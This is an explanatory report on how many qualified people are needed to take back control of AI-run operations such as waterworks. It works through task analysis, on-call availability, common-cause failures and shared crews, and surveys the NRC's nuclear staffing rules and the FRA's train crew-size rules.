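# Minimum human staffing needed to take back AI-run operations

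## What it means to take back an AI-run operation

In an AI-run operation, an AI system makes the routine control decisions, such as which pump runs, how far a valve opens, or which customer gets a refund. People can take such an operation back only if enough of them know the work and can reach the controls. The *staffing floor* is the smallest number of qualified people who must be available for humans to resume control. The idea predates AI because ordinary automation also fails.

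An AI might run a town's water supply, starting and stopping the pumps, dosing the chlorine and deciding when to wash the filters. If a supervisor sees pump settings that make no sense at 2 a.m. and switches the AI off, someone has to run the pumps or decide that they can wait until morning. The number of people the town needs depends on whether the goal is to stop safely, supply enough water for the uses that can't wait, maintain full output by hand, or switch to another machine.

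### Four outcomes, four different numbers

Stopping an operation takes the fewest people. A *safe state* is one in which people can leave a system for a stated time without serious harm. For a waterworks, that usually means turning the pumps off while the town uses the water in its tanks. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written jointly by ten US states and Ontario, include a policy on plants that treat river or lake water with nobody on site. Every major alarm must shut the plant down automatically. A certified operator must be on standby at all times, able to run the plant remotely and close enough to reach it in reasonable time. Under this policy, a safe stop needs one person on call, who doesn't have to act in the first few minutes.

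The "stated time" matters, though, because the safe state lasts only as long as the stored water does. The Board also requires enough treated water in storage to meet demand whenever the automation fails. If the town's tanks hold twelve hours of average use, the safe state ends at around 2 p.m., depending on the morning peak, or much sooner if firefighters need water for a warehouse fire. The stored water must also meet a disinfection rule based on chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time. A falling tank level can shorten the contact time, so the water may become unsafe to drink well before the tanks are empty.

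Before that happens, people have to restore the *essential service*, meaning the part of normal output that must continue during the changeover. For the town this might be safe water at the taps and pressure at the hydrants, without guaranteeing enough water for lawns. At the national level, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, limits essential services to those that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. Its later guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells operators to first identify the minimum set of systems and networks that a critical service requires. A staffing list could start from the same inventory, since each system on it needs somebody who can work it without the AI. On every shift, the waterworks would probably need one person at the control desk, another walking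 between pumps and valves, and somebody to test the water.

How many nights staff should be ready to cover is an open question, but governments have started to plan for long periods. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to cut their control systems off from outside networks during a crisis and to plan for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Australia's target is three months without any connection to other systems or the internet, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. Neither agency wrote these targets mainly with AI failure in mind, but an operator who isolates a plant also loses any AI that runs in a vendor's cloud. Three tired people can cover one night without it, but covering three months takes a roster.

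Restoring full output by hand is harder still, because people must take back all the small jobs the AI was doing at once. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a distillation tower in Japan where, before an AI took over, operators at the materials company ENEOS adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. That is about 96 rounds a day for one tower. If a plant has given twenty such jobs to an AI and cut the shift to match, the remaining crew will be too small to do them all. Even with extra people, manual control may not fully match the AI's performance. ENEOS reports that the AI used about 40% less steam than manual control, so making the same product by hand takes more energy.

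The remaining option is to hand the work to simpler automation or to another AI. The ENEOS operators can stop the AI and go back to the plant's conventional control system. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, recommends that every AI-enabled process have a way back to either traditional automation or manual operation. This option can take very few people, but not the same people as the other options. The town would want an engineer who can tell whether the old controller's settings still suit a plant that has changed since they were last used. Strictly speaking, the town has not taken the operation back if a second machine ends up running it, because people hold control only during the changeover. They also need a plan in case the second machine fails too.

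So the same waterworks has at least four different staffing minimums. A utility that quotes a single figure has to say which outcome it covers and for how long.

Some operations cannot use the least demanding of the four options for more than moments. On a power grid, generation has to match consumption from second to second. Switching everything off causes a blackout, and restarting the grid takes skilled people at many sites. A hospital can postpone surgery and send ambulances elsewhere, but patients on ventilators need care without a break. The American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed CISA's isolation plans as guidance that helps hospitals keep delivering essential services in an emergency. The staffing count for a hospital or a grid therefore starts with the people needed to keep the essential service running, and enough of them have to be on site already. The waterworks can rely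 on an operator who is asleep half an hour away because it has water stored in tanks, but a ventilator ward has no such reserve.

### Who counts towards the floor

*Reversion* is the change from AI or other automation running an operation to people running it, and a manager has to staff it post by post. A *post* is one position that somebody must fill at a given time, such as the control-room desk. The *pool* is all the qualified people who could fill it. It is easy to confuse the size of the pool with the number of posts it can fill. Suppose a town needs to fill two posts at its plant overnight and has eight people on its list. Two are on holiday, one is ill and one has silenced her phone. Of the four who answer, two have not run the plant by hand since the AI arrived. The other two can cover the night, but nobody is left for the morning shift.

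The pair who answered but could not help lacked *recent practice*, meaning they had not done the task themselves recently enough for others to rely on them. In many licensed trades, the law requires recent practice to keep a licence. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI in industrial control may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, but do not say how quickly.

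Taking back an operation also requires *independent access*, meaning credentials, tools, communications and physical entry that still work when the AI and the systems it runs on do not. The town's standby operator may lack this because the laptop reaches the plant through the same network as the AI, the badge depends on a server in the same rack, and the manual exists only online. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board covers part of this for unattended plants by requiring manual control of all treatment equipment, a backup battery for the control system, and step-by-step written procedures that include power and communications failures. CISA advises operators to ask vendors whether their AI products can work on the premises without a constant internet connection, and to retain the ability to disable AI features themselves.

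Access problems are dangerous largely because they can affect everyone at once. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several things meant to back each other up. A storm can cut power to the plant, take down the phone mast and flood the road the standby operator would take. An intruder who has tampered with the AI may also have gained access to the old controller, and a second AI built on the same model may share the first one's fault. Adding more operators does little to protect against this. If all eight of the town's operators log in through one server and that server is down, none of them can take over.

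### Approving, stopping and operating

A person can have authority over an AI-run operation without being able to run it. Organisations often cite a person who approves the AI's decisions, or a stop button, as evidence of human control, but these only give someone authority.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. From the consultant level upwards, there may be no way to take direct control. The user can pause the agent, comment and ask for changes, but cannot take over the task. An observer has only an emergency off switch. The paper discusses agents that browse the web and write reports, and it treats the level of autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. The same is true at a waterworks,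 where the operators' ability to take back the pumps depends partly on choices made years earlier by the builders of the control screen.

Approving an AI's proposals is a narrower skill than running the operation, even with a good control screen. An approver sees a proposal to run pump 3 at 80% and judges whether it looks reasonable. Once the AI is off, the same person has to work out that setting without a proposal, then work out a new one when demand rises at six o'clock.

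The kind of approval matters. Before ENEOS let its AI control the tower directly, operators spent six months reviewing each recommendation and typing the ones they accepted into the control system themselves. They were still working the controls, and could presumably have carried on without the recommendations. CISA and its partners argue that human oversight "maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency". That seems right for operators who enter the changes themselves, but doubtful for those who only click "accept", because they are no longer working the controls.

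Stopping an operation takes less knowledge than restarting it. A relay can shut down a water treatment plant, but restarting it takes a person who understands why it stopped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment* allows equipment that shuts a treatment process down automatically, provided that the restart procedures are manual. (Plants that treat only groundwater, in processes sealed off from contamination, may start automatically.) The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board likewise prohibits automatic startup after a major alarm. This is probably because a needless stop only uses up some stored water, while a restart with the fault still present can send bad water to the whole town.

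An AI that acts directly on the controls widens the gap. CISA urges caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. By the time someone takes over, the tanks may be low and the chlorine out of range. Taking over a plant in that state is harder than running a healthy one, so a staffing minimum based on a quiet night may be too low for an emergency.

### How much AI was running in late 2026

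The town in the example is ahead of ordinary practice, at least in American waterworks. Utilities across the United States have begun to use machine learning to inform operators' decisions, not to automate operations, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. RLCore sells a tool that optimises water systems by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, a company representative says the operator stays in control because the world isn't ready for a completely autonomous algorithm. For example, he says, an operator knows that a football game will increase the load, but the software lacks that information.

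Oil, gas and chemical companies have gone further. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". By 2026, AI had run the ENEOS tower for more than four years, after a first 35-day trial in which nobody had to take over. These accounts come from the companies involved (Yokogawa also sponsored the ENEOS article), and each concerns one section of a plant. In both cases the older safety systems stayed in place underneath the AI. The accounts are good evidence that AI can hold a process steady for years, but they reveal little about what happens when it can't, because ENEOS reports that this has not yet happened at its plant.

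The AI in these plants is a specialised controller, not a chatbot. CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. But language-based agents are arriving through software. By mid-2025, Feng and colleagues could cite agents that fixed reported faults in computer code on their own. In November 2026, Siemens extended an engineering agent to chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants, where it explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules. This affects the fallback to simpler automation, because an AI may in time have written part of it, and the engineer taking over at 2 a.m. would be reading that part for the first time.

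Companies began handing customer service to AI early. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. A chat queue can stop without serious harm because most customers can wait a day, which may be part of why companies were willing to automate it before pumps.

### No published headcount

No law or study found so far gives a headcount specifically for taking back an AI-run operation. Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners leaves the number to each organization. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board comes closest, with a rule that calls for one operator on standby and a daily visit, but it wrote that rule for conventional automation and otherwise asks only for "sufficient staffing". The European Union's AI Act includes rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Lawmakers have postponed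 many of these rules until 2 December 2027 and others until 2 August 2028, according to *AI Omnibus deal*, a critique by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

The minimum staffing number therefore has to come from related evidence: staffing calculations, minimum-crew laws, trials of smaller crews, and experiments on how people take over from automation and how fast their skills fade. Drills and real manual recoveries are a check on this evidence because they show who turned up and what they managed to do.

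## Calculating how many people are needed

Some of the most detailed public work on sizing a crew comes from nuclear power. US regulations fix how many licensed operators each reactor must have, and in the early 2000s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected the owners of more automated reactors to ask for fewer. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005) gives its staff eleven steps for judging such requests. Consultants set out the reasoning behind the steps in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2004). The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) adapts the method to a new licensing rule that lets applicants propose their own minimum crew.

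The steps are for regulators checking a plan, but operators can also use them to write one. The planner lists the functions, chooses the hardest situations, breaks the work into tasks, puts the tasks on a timeline, counts the posts and tests the result. The example is again the AI-run town waterworks, and all its figures are invented.

### From functions to posts

The NRC defines a function as an activity that a plant needs to reach a goal, such as keeping the water disinfected. Analysts assign each function to people, automation or both. To plan for reversion, the town has to repeat this assignment without the AI. A relay can still shut the plant down, but people have to handle pumping, filtering, dosing chlorine, testing the water and warning the public. If the town stops supplying water for lawns, it may have fewer pumps to run, but it still needs all of these functions.

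The town then picks the situations the crew must be able to handle. The NRC looks for those that strain people most, including start-ups, failed instruments, accidents, and faults that spread from one system to another. Fatigue and the time of day also matter. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of its review manual, suggests that five to ten scenarios are enough if they include the heaviest workloads, and notes that the first hour is typically the hardest because extra staff have not arrived yet. The town might use a scenario in which the AI goes offline at 2 a.m. after a storm has muddied the river and a water main has burst.

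Analysts then list the tasks, which have to be small enough to time. The NRC explains that "start pump A" is too coarse. On a modern screen, an operator has to find the right display, find the pump, check that it is the right one and that it is ready to start, open its controls, switch it on and verify that it is running. For each task, analysts record the time available, the time it takes (preferably as a range), where the person has to be, and whether they can do something else meanwhile.

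Staffing calculations also have to include work that has nothing to do with the emergency. The NRC describes a plant shift that had enough people on paper, but the fire brigade's leader was away taking a drug test when a fire broke out. Staff had heard that anyone who didn't finish the test in time would count as unfit for duty, so he stayed, and the brigade fought the fire without a leader for about 30 minutes.

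For the waterworks, the first two hours of manual operation might look like this:

| Task | Minutes after the crew takes control | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Watch tank levels and set pump speeds | 0–120 | Control desk |
| Set valves and start pumps by hand | 0–70 | Pump hall |
| Test the water and adjust the chlorine | 10–100 | Laboratory and dosing room |
| Brief the fire service and health department | 20–35 | Telephone |
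| Wash a clogged filter | 75–115 | Filter gallery |

These tasks add up to 335 minutes of work, or 2.8 people over two hours. Three people could cover that total, but four tasks must be done at once between minutes 20 and 35, so the town needs either a fourth person or a desk operator who can make the calls while watching the tank levels. If the desk operator has a headset and keeps the calls short, three posts will probably be enough: one at the desk, one for pumps and filters, and one for water quality. The NRC calls performance under this sort of load "fragile", because a crew may finish everything on time and still have no slack for one more fault.

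The NRC interprets US reactor crew sizes as reflecting a policy of having enough operators to run the plant safely "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". On that principle the town would fill four posts, but the calculations below use three.

### Whether the crew can arrive in time

The *time margin* is the time before serious harm occurs minus the time people need to assemble, gain access, understand the situation and act. The NRC makes the same comparison for manual actions at reactors. The time available has to exceed the time required, which has to include diagnosis, communication, travel and calling in any extra staff.

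Suppose the town's tanks are two-thirds full when the AI stops, which leaves 8 hours of water. Reaching enough people by phone takes 1 hour and travel takes 1.5. Logging in takes another 0.5, working out what state the plant is in takes 1, and getting safe water flowing takes 2. That makes 6 hours, so the time margin is 2 hours.

The NRC accepts, as one approach, a margin as long as the slowest recovery from any single plausible mistake. If the town's worst plausible mistake is to send badly dosed water into a main, and flushing it out takes 90 minutes, the crew has time to make that mistake once. Delays are a bigger worry, since the margin disappears if every step takes a third longer than planned. The margin also shrinks if nobody notices the problem straight away, because the tanks start emptying when the plant stops working properly, possibly well before the first phone call. NRC staff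 look harder at margins under 30 minutes and want at least two methods of checking the estimate.

Suppose the same AI runs the next town's waterworks, which also has 8 hours of water. One crew could start the first plant, leave it running on fixed settings with its automatic shutdown in place, and drive to the second. If the second plant adds 2.5 hours, the crew finishes after 8.5 hours, half an hour after the second town's water runs out. The two towns therefore need two crews, even though one crew has enough people to do the work at either plant.

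The same calculation shows when people can wait at home. A crew already on site skips the phone calls and the journey, so it needs 3.5 hours instead of 6. If the stored water lasts longer than 6 hours, an on-call crew can in principle restore service in time. If it lasts between 3.5 and 6 hours, the crew has to be at the plant. Below 3.5 hours, even a crew on site is too slow, and the town needs bigger tanks or a quicker way to restore service. The NRC sees the same trade-off in reactors that cool themselves by gravity and convection, which give operators more time and may allow smaller shifts because more staff have time to come in.

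### From posts to a pool

If the crew has to be on site day and night, the town needs several employees for each post. A week has 168 hours, so three posts need 504 hours of work. Someone on a 40-hour week might average 33 hours on shift after leave, illness and training. Dividing 504 by 33 gives 15.3 people. If one job in ten is usually vacant, the town has to divide again by 0.9, which gives a pool of 17.

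The *coverage factor* is the number of people employed for each post filled around the clock. Here it is 5.1 before allowing for vacancies and 5.7 after. Under the NRC's review manual, reactor owners should similarly have enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations. Each extra post therefore requires about six more people, and a fourth would raise the town's pool from 17 to 23.

An on-call list can be shorter, but then the town has to allow for people who can't come. Suppose that each person on the list is available with probability 0.7. "Available" has to mean that they answer the phone, are sober and rested, have recent practice and can get into the plant and its systems. If one person's availability doesn't depend on anyone else's, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* people out of *n* are available:

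C(*n*, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The town cannot fill its three posts when only zero, one or two people are available. With eight people on the list, the chance of this is 1.1%, which just misses a target of 99% reliability. With nine, it falls to 0.4%, so the town needs nine people on its list.

The town needs six people to run two twelve-hour shifts on the first day, and the formula gives a list of 14. That is fewer than twice the nine needed for one shift, because a larger group is less likely to fall far below its average turnout. Fourteen is still a small number for a long outage. If seven in ten are available, about ten people have to share 504 hours of work a week, or roughly 50 hours each. They could probably do that for a week or two, but it would be much harder to keep up for the three months in Australia's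 isolation target.

The formula also assumes that everyone on the list is interchangeable, which is why the NRC wants a staffing plan to identify who can substitute for whom. Suppose only three of the town's nine people know how to test the water. The chance that none of the three is available is 2.7%, so the town misses its 99% target on that post alone. It needs at least four people who can do the tests, and probably more to keep the whole crew above 99%.

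### When everyone is missing at once

The weakest part of the on-call calculation is its assumption that each person's availability is independent of everyone else's. On a holiday weekend, each person's chance of being available might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and a list of nine would then fill three posts only 77% of the time.

A common-cause failure can be worse. Suppose that in one AI failure out of twenty, the same event also cuts off everyone on the list, perhaps because the phone alerts and remote logins run on the network whose failure took the AI down. The chance of filling three posts is then 0.95 × 0.996, or about 94.6%. Lengthening the town's list from nine people to fifty raises the chance only to 95%, which is the limit no matter how many names are added.

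Adding a second way to reach people and get them in helps much more. If it is as reliable as the first and fails independently of it, both will fail in only one of every 400 AI failures. The original nine people then fill the three posts 99.3% of the time. Under the NRC's 2026 guidance, the engineers who advise reactor crews need a main and a backup method of communication, different enough that one event is unlikely to disable both.

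Once a list is long enough on paper, the next thing to buy is probably a separate phone system or a physical key. Nobody knows the true value of the one-in-twenty figure, though. A utility can use a few months of unannounced test calls to estimate how often its staff miss a call, but an event that cuts off everyone may not happen in that time.

### When the work is a queue

While a waterworks needs a few posts filled at the same time, an office that has handed its casework to an AI needs enough people to handle the volume of cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI handles 10,000 customer cases a day and a person can handle 40. Replacing the AI completely would take 250 people a day, and few companies would keep that many in reserve. But if only 8% of the cases are essential, such as those of customers locked out of their money, 20 people can handle the 800 essential cases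 each day.

Those are the numbers of people at work each day, so the company has to employ more. With eight-hour shifts, seven days a week, and the same allowances for leave and vacancies, it needs about 38 employees to have 20 at work each day. Full replacement would require about 470 employees.

The smaller figure holds only if staff already know which 800 cases are urgent. If the AI used to do the sorting, people now have to find those cases among all 10,000. At one minute per case, that takes 167 hours a day, or 21 more people, which doubles the crew. A simple rule, such as giving locked accounts a separate phone line, could avoid most of this work, but the company has to set it up beforehand.

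After five days, the other 92% of cases have built up to a backlog of 46,000, or 1,150 days of work for one person, and some that could wait on Monday have become urgent by Friday. A plan to handle only the 8% therefore needs a time limit, like the safe state at the waterworks.

### How many sites one person can handle

A company with several AI-run sites will be tempted to put one person in charge of many of them. Researchers who study teams of robots call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula for it in 2003, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives in this form:

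fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot. *FleetScape* (2026) describes researchers still using these two kinds of measurement to estimate how many drones one person can control.

Suppose that each waterworks under AI control needs 5 minutes of a supervisor's attention and can then run for 55 minutes. The formula gives a fan-out of (55 + 5) / 5 = 12, so one person can supervise 12 sites. After the AI stops, each site might need 10 minutes of attention and be safe to leave for only 10. The fan-out is then 2, and the same 12 sites need six people. A company with only one supervisor will be five people short when it has to take over. Even six is optimistic, because the formula leaves no time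 for switching between sites and assumes that a supervisor's sites never need help at the same time.

Estimates of how many robots one person can manage vary widely. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that earlier studies put the limit at eight to twelve. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they thought the limit depended heavily on the task. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though the supervisor's workload repeatedly exceeded an overload threshold. Those robots were still doing most of their own steering, so the result is more relevant to watching a fleet than to taking it back.

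*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight deteriorated when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. None of this gives a staffing number for waterworks, so a utility would have to measure its own neglect and interaction times with the AI switched off.

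### Sharing a crew between sites

Sharing people between sites saves staff as long as the sites fail at different times. Suppose twenty towns share their crews and each town's AI fails independently on one night in a hundred. Two crews are then enough on all but about one night in a thousand, whereas the towns would need twenty crews if they didn't share.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a version of this problem for driverless cars in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. Safety drivers require one person per car at all times, while a remote centre provides people only when a car needs help. They found remote centres substantially more efficient, even when each request for help produces a large batch of tasks. In that arrangement, the car sends its current state, software simulates many possible futures, and several people at once choose a path for each.

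Requests that arrive in large batches require a different staffing calculation from those at an ordinary call centre, which arrive one by one and whose random peaks a big team can absorb. In Daw and colleagues' model, the number of staff grows in proportion to batch size. They note that similar batches occur in disasters and mass-casualty emergencies.

A fault in shared software would produce the biggest batch. If one faulty update stops the AI in all twenty towns, they need twenty crews, or sixty posts, on the same night. The two crews they share can save two towns, or perhaps a few more if some have a full day of water and can wait. Towns that share crews may well run the same AI, because towns that buy the same AI have the most to gain from sharing people who know it. The NRC lets one engineer advise several reactor sites only if their designs are the same or similar and an analysis shows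 that the workload is manageable. That rule makes sense because the engineer has to know the plant, but similar sites are also more likely to need help at the same time.

Towns could reduce the risk by installing updates on different nights, so that a faulty update stops a few plants instead of twenty. Otherwise, they have to size the shared staff pool for the largest number of sites that one event can stop.

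### Situations missing from the task list

The main objection to the method is that it counts only tasks that somebody thought of. The NRC concedes in a footnote that traditional task analysis suits clearly defined situations and works less well for unanticipated ones, which can pose the greatest risk to safety. *Validation of the Minimum Staff Complement for the NRU Reactor* (Dadashi, Dadashi and Hughes), a study of a Canadian research reactor, also describes the estimate as particularly hard for abnormal conditions, when tasks and priorities change and some equipment may be unavailable.

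The objection is probably stronger for AI-run operations. At a conventional plant, the task list can start from what operators do every day, but at a plant that an AI has run for years, people may never have done some of the work. For example, the AI might have been making up for a leaking valve with hundreds of small adjustments a day, without anyone knowing about the leak. Those adjustments would not be on the crew's timeline, and the crew would find out about the leak when the pressure dropped.

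One option is to add someone who can reason about the plant from first principles. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US reactors added a technical advisor to each shift. The NRC's 2026 guidance replaces that post with a more flexible one. Each plant must have engineering expertise available in all conditions, in case the crew meets a situation that its procedures and training don't cover. The engineer can work from elsewhere, but must have data similar to the crew's and keep track of the plant's state. The NRC has accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes. Engineers only advise the crew and don't operate the controls unless they also hold an operating post.

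For the town, this means one more on-call post. If each engineer is available 70% of the time, the list needs four engineers for a 99% chance of reaching one. The post seems well worth having, but it answers only part of the objection. An engineer may work out that a valve is leaking, but somebody still has to operate it by hand all night, and the three people on shift are already busy.

The other reply is to run a *validation test*, which checks, usually in a simulator, whether a proposed crew can handle the hardest expected situations. The NRC calls validation the most important step of its review. It relied partly on such a test when it let NuScale, a reactor designer, do without a separate technical advisor.

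An inexpensive first check is to have experts talk through each scenario using a chart of who is doing what. The NRC's consultants warn that this tends to miss how much task times vary and how workload builds up when people do several things at once. One confident person can also dominate the discussion. Computer models of the crew, which run the same scenario many times with varying task times, are better for finding moments when nobody is free. But they often depend on estimated inputs and require skilled people to build.

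Simulator tests with real operators are the most convincing and the most expensive. The NRC wants them to run in real time, with the people who would normally do the work. The average crew has to be as fast as the plan assumed, and every crew has to finish within the time available with its margin intact. A crew may fail because of a badly designed screen, so adding people isn't always the solution.

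A test can include a situation that the crew doesn't expect, though not one that nobody has imagined. The NRC recommends scenarios in which the procedures don't exist or don't work, and suggests adding a second failure while operators are still dealing with the first. At the waterworks, the examiner could open a drain valve without telling anyone, during the fifteen minutes when the desk operator is on the phone. If the three people can't cope, the town has a reason to fill the fourth post. Success would be some evidence that they can handle a surprise.

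Finding people to test may be the hardest part. The consultants point out that a new reactor design has few or no trained operators, and an AI-run plant could end up the same way if its operators retire or lose practice. Test results also go out of date, because changes to equipment, procedures or training can affect whether operators can still perform the actions. The NRC therefore expects plants to keep monitoring this. An AI update can change how a plant runs without anyone rewriting a procedure, so the town would need to review its task list after each major update and repeat the hardest tests if the work has changed.

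## What minimum-crew laws require

The town doesn't have to act on its own calculation, but in a few industries the law sets a minimum crew or makes the operator justify one. Almost all of these laws set the number of posts to be filled. Few cover the pool of people available to fill them, and the numbers are often based on little evidence.

### Nuclear reactors

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US rules required a running reactor to have one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator who could be on call instead of on site, according to the NRC. Senior operators may direct other operators as well as work the controls themselves. The legal minimum in the control room was therefore one person.

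In 1983 the NRC replaced this with a table, usually called by its place in the federal code, 10 CFR 50.54(m). It sets the number of licensed people who must be on site on every shift. Some of its entries are:

| Site | Reactors running | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One reactor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 2 | 3 | 4 |
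| Three reactors, three control rooms | 3 | 4 | 6 |

While a reactor runs, a senior operator must stay in its control room and a licensed person must stay at the controls. Operating licences commonly let a shift fall below the minimum for up to two hours when someone is unexpectedly absent, as long as managers start looking for a replacement at once.

A second running reactor adds one person to the minimum crew if it shares the first one's control room, and three if it has its own. Sharing works as long as the two reactors don't have emergencies at the same time. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling of several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The NRC then asked US plants to work out what staff they would need if one event hit every reactor on a site.

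The table leaves out the total number of licensed people needed to cover every shift. With the five shift rotations in the NRC's review manual, filling the four posts at a single running reactor takes at least 20 licensed people. They must also stay in practice to keep their licences active.

The NRC says the table came from studies and investigations that it, the industry and others carried out after the Three Mile Island accident. That makes the table an informed judgement, but the accident itself is weak evidence for the particular numbers. Two operators were in the control room when the accident began, and their foreman and supervisor soon joined them, so the crew was already about as big as the 1983 rule would require. They cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading reading led them to think the reactor had too much water. Two more people with the same training might well have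 agreed with them. The technical advisor the NRC added to each shift seems a better safeguard against that mistake than more operators.

The NRC designed the table for large water-cooled reactors and concedes that its numbers could be too high or too low for other designs. Part 53, the licensing rule it issued in March 2026, drops the table. Instead, an applicant proposes the number of operators, their positions and their qualifications, and the NRC approves the staffing plan as part of the plant's licence.

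How much the applicant has to prove depends on what happens after a shutdown. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so an ordinary reactor still needs cooling to be safe, and in some designs people have to help provide it. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, divides plants into two classes on this basis. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant meets five criteria in section 53.800. Roughly, the design has to keep radiation within its limits, perform its safety functions and preserve its layers of defence without relying on anyone to act, and a plausible human error must not be able to disable the features it relies on. A plant that fails any of the criteria is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant.

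The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires analyses of the operators' work showing that an interaction-dependent plant's proposed crew can maintain the safety functions in every mode of operation. A self-reliant plant needs only enough "generally licensed" operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and to keep somebody responsible for the plant at all times. The general licence comes from the rule itself and covers people who complete the plant's NRC-approved programme, so the NRC doesn't license these operators individually.

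In principle, a self-reliant plant could have a single operating post. With a coverage factor of five, it would need five people, compared with the twenty implied by the old table.

The plant needs more staff than the single post, however. It has to give its generally licensed operators live data and the means to send out operations and maintenance workers promptly, which assumes that there are workers to send. Its staffing plan also has to cover maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection, fire brigades, security and emergency response. An AI company that cited the single post as proof that its own plant needed only one person would be leaving out most of the rule.

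Licensed operators in both classes must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. This access requirement matters more as operators work farther from the reactor. The NRC's guidance allows for one control room that runs several sites, and for portable devices that let staff monitor a plant from elsewhere. A staffing plan has to count the time staff need to log in from home as well as their travel time.

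The 10-minute standard for engineering help requires an on-site engineer to reach the crew within that time, but an engineer who works elsewhere only has to answer the request. An off-site engineer can therefore meet the standard without having diagnosed anything. The qualifications are stricter, as the engineer needs to know the plant and hold either a degree in engineering or physical science or a professional engineer's licence.

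Two passages in the guidance are directly relevant to AI. One describes a hypothetical specialist who can troubleshoot the software behind new systems and "assume control if the systems fail and backups must be used". A waterworks that had given control of its pumps to an AI would want such a specialist. The other passage warns against giving a supervisor control work as well, because someone who is busy with the controls can lose track of the plant as a whole. This limits how far a small crew can combine jobs, and the town's plan for its desk operator to watch the tanks while phoning the fire service may already exceed that limit.

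Part 53 is too new for any plant to have operated under it. It is good evidence that a regulator known for caution will accept a very small crew when a plant is designed to stay safe without human action. But that safety depends on physical processes that continue when everything else has stopped, and the waterworks has no equivalent once its tanks are empty. The NRC also regulates only safety, so its minimum doesn't include the people needed to keep generating electricity.

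### Trains

Crews on American freight trains shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, as technology took over more of the work. Until 2024, no federal regulation specifically set a minimum. The two are usually a locomotive engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems and other unexpected events. The debate over keeping the conductor therefore resembles the debate over staffing an AI-run plant, because in both cases the person is most useful when something has gone wrong.

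The US rail-safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, made two-person train crews the default in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). Crew members count only if they travel with the train. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the second person may ride outside the cab if they can talk directly to the engineer and still do their job, and may step off when a task requires it. The rule does not cover remotely controlled trains or certain passenger and tourist trains.

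The rule also gives railways several ways to run trains with one person. Small and regional railways that had done so for at least two years before the rule took effect may continue, even with hazardous cargo, if they notify the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and adopt certain safety measures. They may start new one-person services on similar terms if the cargo is not hazardous. The largest railways need permission, as does any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person. Applicants must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two and, if approved, report on the operation's safety every year. Georgia Central Railway applied in November 2025 to run one-person trains on two of its lines, according to an FRA notice.

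Many of the one-person trains need an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes when the engineer stops touching the controls. At low speeds the alarm comes after roughly two minutes. The alerter can stop the train if the engineer collapses, as a second crew member would, but it can't secure the train afterwards. The train then stays in place only as long as its air brakes hold. FRA rules forbid railways to rely on air brakes to hold an unattended train, so somebody has to set hand brakes on the cars. The FRA argues that a lone crew member can't do this without breaking other rules.

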